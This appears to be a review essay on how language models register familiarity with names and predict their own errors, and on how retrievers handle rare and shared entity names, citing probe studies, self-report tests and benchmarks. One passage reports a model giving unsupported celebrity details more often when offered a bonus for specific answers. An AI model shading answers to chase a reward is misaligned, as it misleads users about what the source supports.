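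This account covers only part of what the model does. It predicts that activating the features for unfamiliar names would make the model decline the question about Jordan, but the model still answered. Most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. The researchers examined only a handful of prompts in one model, so they didn't measure how often familiar names lead to errors like the one about Karpathy.

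### Familiarity with a name without the facts

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each category. Each question asked for one sentence on who the person was or what the place was.

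Brzezinka measured how concentrated the model's activity was just before it began to answer. If a neuron has activation aᵢ, its share of a layer's activity is:

pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ (a₁² + a₂² + …)

The concentration is the sum of the squared shares, p₁² + p₂² + …. If ten neurons are equally active, each has a share of 0.1 and the concentration is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one of them has 90 per cent of the activity and the rest is split evenly among the other nine, the concentration is about 0.81. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares, which is high when activity is spread out. Neither measure requires training on labelled examples.

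Researchers often use a statistic called AUROC to report how well a measure separates two groups, such as famous and obscure athletes. It is the probability that the measure ranks two randomly chosen athletes, one from each group, in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The better of the two measures separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer and measure worked best, but chance can't explain them. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels on famous and invented athletes and picked the best layer again, the AUROC exceeded about 0.71 in only 5 per cent of shuffles.

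The models' answers hardly reflected this distinction. Brzezinka collected five answers about each of the 126 athletes from each of the four models, or 2,520 in all. A classifier found two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged answer. The other 99.88 per cent were direct statements, although two-thirds of the questions concerned obscure or invented athletes.

Asking for one sentence may have discouraged the models from declining, but they could still decline. Google's Gemma-4-12B received the same questions and declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and seven of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model also separated famous names from obscure ones internally, but it never declined all five times for any athlete. Whether a model declines in response to this internal signal therefore seems to depend a great deal on how developers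 train it, as the earlier comparisons of declining on invented names also suggested.

The signal also predicted accuracy poorly. It was nearly as strong in the smallest Bielik model as in the largest, but the smallest got all five answers entirely right for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 19. Under more lenient grading, the counts were six and 33. Some answers failed the strict grading because a length limit cut them short, but many contained real errors, such as crediting the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

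A model needs less text to become familiar with a name than to learn a specific fact about it. Any mention of the Tavrinmoor Institute may make its name more familiar, but the model can learn the founding year only from the few pages that give it. A name can therefore become familiar long before the model can answer most questions about it.

Familiarity also depends only on the name, but whether a model has learned the answer depends on the question too. A model may have learned that Lewandowski plays football but not which titles he has won. A signal based only on his name would be the same whether the question was about his sport or his titles, so it could not be used to predict that the model will answer the first correctly and the second wrongly.

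### Predicting errors before the model answers

A more useful signal would predict whether the model can answer a particular question. Researchers often look for such a signal by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Gottesman and Geva (2024), as summarised by Ferrando and colleagues, found that a probe given only the activations for an entity's name can estimate how accurately the model answers questions about that entity. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Brzezinka, used only the activations for the question to predict whether answers would be correct, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

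In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" might say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. The error comes from a real association, so inside the model it may look much like a correct answer.

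To test this, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B 12,293 questions based on Wikidata, and it answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they stopped information about the entity's name from reaching the rest of the computation and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they treated the error as coming from an association with the name. They found 1,406 such errors, while the other 7,381 depended less on the name and were closer to generic guesses.

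The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Errors from associations with the name | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations for the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the activations just before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
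| Entity's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes detected generic guesses well but often missed errors that came from associations with the name. This is partly a result of the researchers sorting errors by how much they relied on the name. Correct answers also rely on the name, so the name-based errors were bound to resemble them in that respect. However, these errors also closely resembled correct answers on measurements that were not used for sorting.

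Page views alone detected the generic guesses almost as well as the probes did. Much of what the probes learned may therefore be that the model makes more mistakes about obscure entities. That correlation is useful for deciding when to search for documents, but it doesn't show that the model has a sense of whether a particular answer is right.

Errors from associations were most common for popular entities. In the least popular third of the sample's popularity range, the model gave 5 per cent correct answers, 1 per cent errors from associations and 94 per cent other errors. In the most popular third, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent. Associations therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the errors about the least popular entities and 29 per cent of those about the most popular. This suggests that a probe should be better at detecting invented facts about the Tavrinmoor Institute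 than mistakes about a famous laboratory.

The same difference limits how well training teaches a model to decline questions. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made generic guesses, it declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind but only 28 per cent of questions where associations led it to a wrong answer.

Brzezinka also tried to predict which answers about famous athletes would be wrong. Where there were enough right and wrong answers to compare, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models or grading standards. The concentration of activity predicted errors no better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word.

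Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. With five answers per athlete, this predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger Bielik models. Measures of concentration were tested only on famous athletes, whereas this method was also tested on obscure and invented ones, for whom errors are easy to predict. Brzezinka's conclusion that this method succeeds where measures of concentration fail therefore rests on an unfair comparison.

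Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that predicted errors in a chat model's answers, excluding refusals, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. So models may have some signal of uncertainty about their answers, but it is much weaker than their signal for familiar names.

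Even when a model holds some trace of the right answer, it may write another. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested whether the first token of the correct answer could be read from a model's intermediate layers. In a substantial fraction of failures it could, but another token won at the final layer. They measure the outcome by a margin:

margin = score of the correct token − score of its strongest rival

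The model chooses the correct token only if it scores higher than every other token. The scores depend partly on how common each token is, so a rare founder's name may start at a disadvantage to a common one. In most of the models, raising the support for the correct token to its usual level in successful answers recovered that token in most failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong, so a readable first token doesn't mean the model could have given the whole answer.

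### What models report about their own knowledge

Most users cannot see a model's activations, but they can ask it whether it recognises a name. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Brzezinka, found that models could largely predict whether they could answer a question. Yin and colleagues (2023) built a test of whether models can recognise the limits of their knowledge.

Asking a model whether it knows a name can be misleading. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma yes-or-no questions of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" The model tended towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering it towards "unknown" made "yes" less likely for known entities, so the familiarity signal has some influence on the model's answers, but not enough to overcome its general tendency to agree.

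In their NameRank survey, Li and Shi avoided models' tendency to say "yes" by asking three models which of two entities they knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither. They almost never preferred an invented name to one they knew, but most of the 3,350 pairs contained two real entities.

The researchers combined each model's choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, a method also used for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each entity a strength s, and in its basic form the probability of choosing entity A over entity B is:

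s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If A is three times as strong as B, the model should choose A 75 per cent of the time. Li and Shi used a version that also allows ties.

The three models' rankings had correlations of between 0.53 and 0.61 with the share of the survey's 36 models that recognised each entity, which reflects how widely known it is. Among entities that a model knew, its rankings had practically no correlation (−0.09 to 0.04) with how well it had described each entity in the main survey. Li and Shi conclude that models report general fame instead of examining their own knowledge.

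The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It relies on a score for how much of a reference biography each answer covered, and some biographies contain much more specific detail than others. A model could know a great deal about someone and still score low because its facts weren't in the biography. Li and Shi say these scores do not measure how deeply a model knows one entity compared with another. Each score also came from a single answer, which adds noise and pushes the correlation towards zero.

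The three models' rankings agreed with each other at about 0.9, which Li and Shi take as further evidence that the models report fame. But models trained on similar text probably learn more about the same entities, so accurate reports of their own knowledge could produce similar rankings.

A more informative test used pairs in which the model had recognised one entity in the main survey but not the other.

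| Model | Chose the one it knew | Chose the one it didn't know | Said it recognised neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 9% | 16% |

When the models chose one of the two entities as the one they knew better, they were right 82 to 89 per cent of the time. Fame could explain some of this, because a model usually knows the more famous entity. In 14 to 69 pairs per model, however, the model knew only the less famous one. The models chose the more famous entity in at most 9 per cent of these pairs, and more often said they recognised neither. If they had been reporting fame alone, they should have chosen it most of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that the models have some access to what they know.

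Someone asking about an obscure institute may therefore find it useful to ask the model whether it recognises the name. A "no" is more useful than a "yes", although the model may sometimes fail to report knowledge that it has. A model that recognises the name may still not know the founder or the founding year, and it may have the wrong institute in mind.

### Generic and shared names

A generic name could produce a false familiarity signal in two ways. Its separate words might be familiar even though the model has learned nothing about the entity, or the whole name might be familiar because a better-known entity shares it.

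There is little evidence that models treat the name of a person or film as known just because its parts are familiar. "Wilson Brown" is made of two ordinary English names, and *20 Angry Men* differs from the famous *12 Angry Men* only in its number, but both activated Gemma's direction for unknown entities. Claude didn't treat Michael Batkin as known, despite his familiar first name. In Wang and Song's recognition test, models were no more likely to claim to recognise an invented name if it contained a celebrity's first name or surname.

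An unfamiliar institute's name might trigger the default of declining to answer less strongly than an unfamiliar person's name would. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for first names helps activate the features for unfamiliar names, and "Institute for Soil and Water Research" contains no personal name. Gemma combines the whole name at its final token, which here is the very common word "Research". It is an open question whether Gemma would represent the name there as one unfamiliar entity or as a set of familiar words.

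The wording of a name seems to affect the signal. In Brzezinka's tests, the concentration of activity separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should have known almost nothing about either group. Slight familiarity with the real names may explain some of this separation. Any remaining separation suggests that the signal also responds to how natural or common a name looks.

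A shared name is a more serious problem, because the signal can be correct and still mislead. If the model has learned about the large state laboratory called the Institute for Soil and Water Research, that name is familiar and the model knows who founded it. The model would then name the laboratory's founder, Paul Okerlund, when someone asks about the small institute in Harrowmere. By Cheang and colleagues' account, this error should be hard to detect with a probe, because the model is recalling a true fact in the usual way, but about the wrong institute.

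In a related test, Wang and Song gave three models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with celebrities, and asked for each person's occupation, age and country. They told the models to use only the text and to answer that the information couldn't be determined if it was missing. One text said only that someone named Sheryl Crow enjoyed walking and grew vegetables. GPT-5.6 Luna gave this person's occupation as entertainment, which is right for the singer but has no basis in the text.

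When the texts left out these details, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 per cent of the time, age group 14.9 per cent and country 6.8 per cent. It did this about 1 per cent of the time for names one letter away from a celebrity's, and never for unrelated made-up names or names that shared only a first name or surname with the celebrity. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised nearly all the celebrities but made none of these errors, so a familiar name doesn't have to lead to a wrong-entity answer.

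The instructions also affected how often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation. When Wang and Song offered it a bonus for every specific answer, the share of texts for which it did so rose from 17.0 to 29.3 per cent. When they added a warning that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure, the share fell to zero. Users who know that an institute has a famous namesake could give a similar warning, but the warning can't supply facts about the institute that the model never learned.

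Neither Ferrando and colleagues, Brzezinka, nor the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku compared the familiarity signal for generic and distinctive names. Such a comparison would need pairs of real institutes with similar amounts of training text, one with a name like "Tavrinmoor Institute" and the other with a name made of common words. If the signal were stronger for the common-word name even when nothing else had that name, the words themselves would be creating false familiarity. Researchers could then repeat the test with names shared with a famous institute, and check whether adding a town such as Harrowmere to the question weakens the signal.

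## Finding documents about the right entity

Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, but only if the search finds a page about the right entity. The word "Tavrinmoor" appears on only a dozen or so pages, all about the institute. The phrase "Institute for Soil and Water Research" also appears on nearly 1,200 pages about the state laboratory. A retriever is a program that searches a collection and ranks the results. Most retrievers either match words or compare vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

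### Matching words

The standard formula for matching words is BM25. Researchers at City University in London built the first search system to use it in the 1980s and 1990s. For each word in the search, a page receives:

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)) × f(k + 1) ÷ (f + k(1 − b + b × length ÷ average length))

Here N is the number of pages in the collection, n is the number that contain the word, and f is the number of times it occurs on this page. The constants k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. The first factor gives rare words more weight. The second factor increases with f but never exceeds k + 1, which is 2.2 when k is 1.2. It equals 1 when the word occurs once on a page of average length.

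Suppose a collection has a million pages. The weights might then be:

| Word | Pages containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tavrinmoor | 12 | 11.3 |
| Harrowmere | 40 | 10.1 |
| Soil | 10,000 | 4.6 |
| Institute | 50,000 | 3.0 |
| Water | 100,000 | 2.3 |
| Research | 200,000 | 1.6 |

The word "Tavrinmoor" alone adds 11.3 to the scores of the right pages and nothing to any others. The four main words of the other institute's name add up to 11.5, but they add at least as much to pages about the laboratory. A laboratory page of average length that uses each word five times scores 20.4 and ranks above the institute's page. Adding "Harrowmere" to the search raises the small institute's page to 21.6, just above that laboratory page. A laboratory page that used each word ten times would still rank higher, with 22.6.

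Word matching also fails when the page and the question use different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a passage about the "villain Sauron" would answer. Names cause a similar problem, because writers often name an entity once and then call it something like "the institute". *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) describes a search system that deals with this by labelling each passage with names from its title, heading and text.

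### Comparing vectors

Dense retrieval compares meanings instead of words. In the system that Karpukhin and colleagues built, called DPR, one neural network turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers and another does the same for each passage. The score is the dot product of the two vectors:

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

DPR computes the vectors for 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance, so a search only has to compute the question's vector. Training adjusts both networks until questions score higher with passages that answer them than with other passages. DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4 per cent of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 59.1 per cent for BM25.

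But a single vector can't preserve every detail of a passage, and an unusual name is easily lost. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, explains that the vector often captures what type of thing a question is about without distinguishing it from similar things. A search for the Tavrinmoor Institute could therefore return pages about other soil institutes that don't contain the word "Tavrinmoor". The laboratory's pages match a search for the Harrowmere institute in both meaning and wording, so neither method can easily separate the two unless the question includes the town.

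What a retriever's underlying model learned before retrieval training can also affect the ranking. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) gave eight dense retrievers pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they stated. The more strongly a retriever's underlying model favoured one answer, the more the retriever's score favoured the sentence containing it, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.52. The tendency was weaker but still present when the sentence with the expected answer was about a different relation, such as place of death instead of place of birth.

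If a retriever's model already associates the institute's name with Paul Okerlund, passages that mention him may score higher than passages about Ilse Brandvold. The test used single sentences, and only facts for which the model already favoured the usual answer, so it doesn't show how often this changes real search results.

### The first tests on rare and shared names

Dense retrieval's early success came mostly on questions about well-known subjects. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from Wikidata, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" BM25 found a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 72.0 per cent of the questions, while the dense retriever DPR did so for only 49.7 per cent. DPR could handle rare entities only if its training had included questions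 of the same form.

In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) directly tested how retrievers handle shared names. They collected groups of Wikidata entities with the same name, called AmbER sets, and used page views to identify the most popular entity in each set. They wrote questions that only one entity's page could answer. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" must refer to a trombonist, but one retriever ranked the president's page first and the trombonist's sixth.

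The table shows the results for questions about people. TF-IDF is an older method related to BM25. BLINK and Bootleg use entity linking to choose a database entry, then fetch its page.

| Retriever | Right page first, most popular bearer | Right page first, other bearers | Namesake ranked above right page, other bearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 27.0% |
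| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 28.7% |

TF-IDF and DPR did almost equally badly on the less popular people, but for different reasons. TF-IDF, which matches words, usually found the name but ranked the wrong person with that name above the right one. DPR, a dense retriever, made this mistake on only 27 per cent of the questions, so for at least 65 per cent its first result was about neither the right person nor a namesake in the test.

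TF-IDF favors popular people even though its formula contains no information about popularity. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because popular entities have longer Wikipedia pages, which repeat the search words more often. The laboratory page in the BM25 example ranks higher for the same reason.

The questions contained enough information to identify the right person. When seven people chose between three pages for about 120 questions, they picked the right page at least 98 per cent of the time, while the retrievers did so 43 to 80 per cent of the time. Finding the right page was also the main obstacle to answering. In the tests on things other than people, a model that was given the right page scored 85.1 on questions about the most popular entity with a given name and 81.8 on questions about the others with that name. With 20 pages from DPR, the scores were 31.3 and 20.4.

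### Whether newer retrievers still miss rare entities

Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) showed in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* that dense retrieval can match rare names reliably, contrary to what some researchers had argued. They trained a dense retriever to imitate a word-matching one. Ordinary dense retrievers have since improved too. In tests reported in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025), two newer ones scored 71.0 and 72.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, compared with 71.2 per cent for BM25. Adding a stored vector for each entity named in the text raised the first score to 76.8 per cent. For an ambiguous name such as "Apple", their system supplies the vectors of every entity it knows by that name and uses the context to weight them. The system takes its entities from Wikipedia, so it can't do this for the Harrowmere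 institute.

An average over all questions can hide the results for the rarest entities. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the questions in PopQA by how frequent the entity was. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top ten passages. RPDR is their own dense retriever.

| Retriever | Rare entities | Frequent entities |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% |
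| BGE | 53.9% | 82.4% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% |

Modern dense retrievers were far better than BM25 on frequent entities but still worse on rare ones. The evidence for a disadvantage on rare entities is weaker in EntityQuestions, where BM25 found the answer to 48.3 per cent of questions about them and NV-Embed, a dense retriever, found the answer to 48.4 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues trace many of Contriever's errors to names that differ only slightly. When asked where John XIX was born, Contriever returned a passage about John X of Antioch, who was born in Syria, instead of one about the pope, who was born in Rome. They explain that "XIX" is rare in training data, so the retriever mostly matches the common word "John". This is a milder version of the problem with the Harrowmere institute, whose name has no rare part to match.

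RPDR generates tens of thousands of questions about rare entities. It then trains a model to reconstruct each text from its vector, and keeps only the questions and answers that the model can recover. If the model reconstructs "John XIX" correctly, the vector has preserved the name. Fine-tuning Contriever on these examples raised its score on rare entities by 22 points. Training on the same number of randomly chosen examples raised it by 14.5 points, so most of the gain came from training on rare entities. The generated questions also resembled those in the test, which probably helped.

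Of 50 cases where RPDR still failed, 72 per cent involved names with unusual spellings or characters, such as Ern Noskó. BM25, which matches words, handles these names well, and a classifier that sent each question to either BM25 or RPDR raised the score on rare entities from 74.5 to 79.1 per cent. Another 24 per cent of the failures came from ambiguous questions, which no retriever can fix. For example, "Who is the creator of Finale?" could refer to an album or a song, but the answer key lists only the musician Madeon. The scoring can also hide confusion between namesakes, since any passage containing "Rome" counts as a success for John XIX, even if it is about another John.

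### Scoring the risk that a search will miss an entity

A developer might want to know which entities a retriever will miss before anyone asks about them. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measure this with a Retrieval Probability Score. They take the entities that Wikidata links to the target, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church. They use the opening paragraph of each linked entity's Wikipedia article as a search, and rank the target among 799 entities unrelated to that search. Then:

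score = searches that place the target in the top 50 ÷ all searches

An entity that reaches the top 50 in two of ten searches scores 0.2. Random ranking would give 50/800, or about 0.06, and Contriever averaged only about 0.11. A page about an architectural style is a very indirect way to search for one church, so a retriever with a low average could still do well when the question names the church.

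The score is more useful for comparing entities. The researchers could predict it fairly well from an entity's vector alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78, so some entities are consistently harder for a given retriever to find. Their system, ARGUS, checks each document for names with a predicted score below 0.3, searches Wikipedia for those names, and adds a copy of the document with the text it finds attached. This improved a standard measure of ranking quality by an average of 4.5 points out of 100 across eight retrievers and three sets of tests.

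ARGUS addresses the shortage of text but not the problem of shared names. Its searches use whole paragraphs, partly to avoid ambiguous names, so the score doesn't measure how often a search returns a namesake instead of the target. ARGUS could even make this confusion more common. If the state laboratory has a Wikipedia article and the Harrowmere institute doesn't, a search for the name they share may attach the laboratory's description to a page about the institute.

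### Names of research methods

Shared names are becoming more common in AI research. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, examined 564,861 AI-related records from 2020 to October 2026 on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. They counted a short label before a colon in the title as the paper's name, as in "PRISM: …", and ignored capitalisation. Of the 144,523 papers with such names, 28,152 (19.5 per cent) shared their name with at least one other paper. There were 148 papers named PRISM, on subjects including spatial models, the analysis of tissue samples and AI safety.

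They measured how often names collide by the probability that two randomly chosen papers have the same name:

collision rate = Σ n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

Here n is the number of papers with a particular name and N is the number of named papers. They also grouped the papers into 200 topics by their abstracts, with the names removed, and calculated the rate separately for pairs within a topic and pairs from different topics. Between 2020–2022 and 2026, the rate for pairs from different topics grew 4.33-fold. The rate for pairs within a topic grew 1.12-fold, which is consistent with no change.

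The rising number of papers doesn't explain the growth, because the rate is calculated per pair. Reuse of names by the same researchers doesn't explain it either, since the rate still grew 4.40-fold when pairs with an author in common were excluded. But a few popular names have a large effect. Among all pairs, regardless of topic, the rate grew 4.52-fold, but only 1.91-fold after the researchers removed six labels for types of publication, such as "review" and "tutorial", and the 20 most common remaining names. Moderately common English words accounted for 12 per cent of the named papers in 2026 but 89 per cent of the matching pairs across topics.

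Ning and colleagues then tested how hard these papers are to find. They picked 1,400 papers with shared names and matched each to a paper that had a unique name, the same year and category, and a title of similar length. Each search consisted of the paper's name and three terms from its abstract. The table shows how often the right paper came first. E5 is a dense retriever.

| Search method | Shared names | Unique names | Gap in points |
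|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, titles only | 59.4% | 85.1% | 25.7 |
| E5, titles only | 46.6% | 61.9% | 15.3 |
| E5, titles and abstracts | 87.9% | 94.8% | 6.9 |

On titles, the gap is smaller for E5 than for BM25, but only because E5 did much worse on unique names. Adding the abstracts more than halved E5's gap and raised its accuracy on both groups. The test favours this method, though, because the search terms came from the same abstracts, while someone who half-remembers a paper may use words that appear nowhere in it.

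The researchers also limited the search to papers with the right name, so the only remaining task was to choose between namesakes. Given only the name, BM25 ranked the right paper first 30.8 per cent of the time. A name alone can't distinguish namesakes much better than chance, which is also why a shared name limits the accuracy of recall from memory. Adding the three terms raised accuracy to 70.6 per cent. DeepSeek-Flash, a language model, reached 89.2 per cent with the same terms and titles, so the titles contained clues that BM25 couldn't use.

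### Context that separates namesakes

The added terms worked best when the namesakes were about different topics. "Cytoplasmic", "perinuclear" and "lymphoblastic" were enough to pick out one paper on blood cells from all 148 called PRISM. Overall, the terms removed 59 per cent of BM25's errors where the wrong paper was on a different topic, but only 24 per cent where it was on the same topic.

Part of that difference could come from names that many papers share, so Ning and colleagues also looked at names shared by only two. BM25 chose correctly 80.0 per cent of the time when the two papers were on different topics and 66.9 per cent when they were on the same one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Only 59 of these papers had a namesake on the same topic, so the second figure is imprecise, but a different method of grouping the papers gave a similar result.

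Two papers called AutoInit are both about setting a neural network's initial weights. The search terms for one of them were "exploding", "initialization" and "vanishing", which describe a problem that both papers address, and BM25 and E5 chose the wrong paper from the titles. One paper tracks how signals pass through the network, while the other tunes a matrix called the Jacobian. A search term for either technique would probably have distinguished them.

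The researchers chose terms that were frequent in the paper's abstract and rare across all abstracts, without checking whether they also applied to its namesakes. BM25 weights words in much the same way. But a word that is rare in the whole collection can still be useless for choosing between two namesakes, because its usefulness depends on how much more often it appears on one's pages than on the other's.

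The running example makes this easy to calculate. There are 12 pages about the Harrowmere institute and 1,200 about the laboratory, so a randomly chosen page is 100 times as likely to be about the laboratory. Suppose a search then keeps only pages that contain one extra word. With invented counts, the result might be:

| Extra word | Institute's pages kept | Laboratory's pages kept | Share about the institute |
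|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 12 | 1,200 | 1% |
| 2011 | 6 | 120 | 5% |
| Harrowmere | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Adding "soil" to the query changes nothing, although only 1 per cent of pages in the collection contain the word. Adding the founding year helps a little. Adding the town nearly solves the problem, but it excludes two relevant pages that don't mention the town.

Entities that share a descriptive name are almost always harder to tell apart. Papers called PRISM can be about anything, so a word or two about the subject often separates them. But every Institute for Soil and Water Research presumably studies soil and water, so institutes with that name nearly always work in the same field and their pages share most of their vocabulary. Dense retrieval may also lose some of its advantage over BM25 when pages are this similar. *RARE* (2026) reports that dense retrievers beat BM25 by less in financial,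 legal and patent documents, which overlap more with one another.

If the question doesn't show which namesake the user means, a search system can ask. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that collects a person's published work. It first runs one web search and has a language model judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the tool asks the user to choose a person, or stops if no user is present. This should work well for an economist and a basketball coach who are both well known. It is less likely to help with the Harrowmere institute, because the first page of results may be only about the laboratory.

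## Answering from documents when names are shared

After a search, the model must identify which pages are about the entity in the question, which is hardest when several entities share the name. It must also weigh those pages against what it learned in training.

### When a document replaces what a model remembers

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, which introduced PopQA, also tested its ten models with documents, adding the top Wikipedia paragraph from a search to each question. This helped most on rare entities. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion weights, using the retriever Contriever, did better than the best GPT-3 model without documents. Across all the questions, Contriever raised that GPT-3 model's accuracy by 7 percentage points. But retrieval could make large models less accurate on popular entities, because the paragraph was sometimes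 misleading.

The researchers therefore had the system search only when an entity's page views fell below a threshold. This improved results by up to 10 per cent and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

A simple calculation, which isn't from the paper, shows why the same search can help with one entity and hurt with another. Let m be the probability that the model is right from memory, d the probability that the paragraph gives the right answer, and o the probability that the model follows the paragraph. If these are independent, adding the paragraph changes accuracy by:

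o × (d − m)

A paragraph given to the model improves its accuracy only if the paragraph is more reliable than the model's memory. Suppose the paragraph is right half the time. For a rare entity, the model might be right from memory 15% of the time and follow the paragraph instead 90% of the time, so accuracy rises by 31.5 points. For a popular entity, it might be right from memory 80% of the time and follow the paragraph only 50% of the time, so accuracy falls by 15 points.

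In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested how readily models follow a text over their memory. They gave Pythia and GPT-2 models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the country's capital. They tried 62,992 combinations of country and city.

The more often a country appeared in Pythia's training text, the more often the model gave its real capital instead of the false one in the statement. Models were more likely to repeat a false capital if it was an obscure city, such as Palikir, than a famous one, such as Beijing. As models got larger, they relied more on memory, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

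Yu and colleagues also found that some attention heads favoured the remembered city and others favoured the one in the prompt. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, they reversed and weakened the output of a single head that favoured the remembered city. The model then gave the city in the prompt 88 per cent of the time and the real capital 4 per cent. Making the model favour the remembered city was harder.

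These were small models, with at most 2.8 billion weights, and a one-sentence falsehood about a capital is very different from a web page. Still, the results suggest why documents should work well for Tavrinmoor. The model has learned little about that name, so it has little that could conflict with a page about the institute.

The model's answer about Harrowmere is harder to predict. The institute's name is familiar because of the state laboratory, so the model may still answer "Paul Okerlund" even when the page says Ilse Brandvold founded the institute. But Brandvold is an obscure name, and models followed the text more often when it contained an obscure city. Yu and colleagues didn't test shared names, so it's unclear which effect would be stronger.

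### How often models merge namesakes

AmbigDocs tests what models do when they have accurate passages about several entities with the same name. Lee and colleagues started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and kept names shared by at most ten entities. They split the entities' articles into 100-word passages. For each name, they looked for two passages about different entities that shared a run of four to nine words. A run of that length suggests a similar topic, while a longer one usually means the passages are nearly identical.

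GPT-4 then wrote questions that the two passages answered differently. The researchers trained a smaller model on these examples to write the rest, and used software to remove questions whose answers the passages didn't support. Finally, a model searched the passages about any other entities with the same name for more answers. The collection has 36,098 questions about 102,624 entities, with an average of 2.9 valid answers per question. The researchers read a sample of 100 and found four with a wrong answer and two with a passage that discussed more than one entity with the same name.

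One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. A complete answer gives both men's names with the right dates. There are four kinds of incomplete answer:

| Type | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Some of the bearers, each named and with the right fact | Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838. |
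| Ambiguous | One fact, without saying which bearer it concerns | Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838. |
| Merged | Several facts, without saying which bearer each concerns | Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930, and again from 1829 to 1838. |
| No answer | None of the valid answers | The passages don't say when he served. |

The merged example is close to what Llama 2 7B wrote. The model described two senators as one man whose second term began a century before his first.

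The next table shows how five models did when they received up to five passages, all containing a valid answer, and no worked examples.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 6.5% |
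| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 3.1% |

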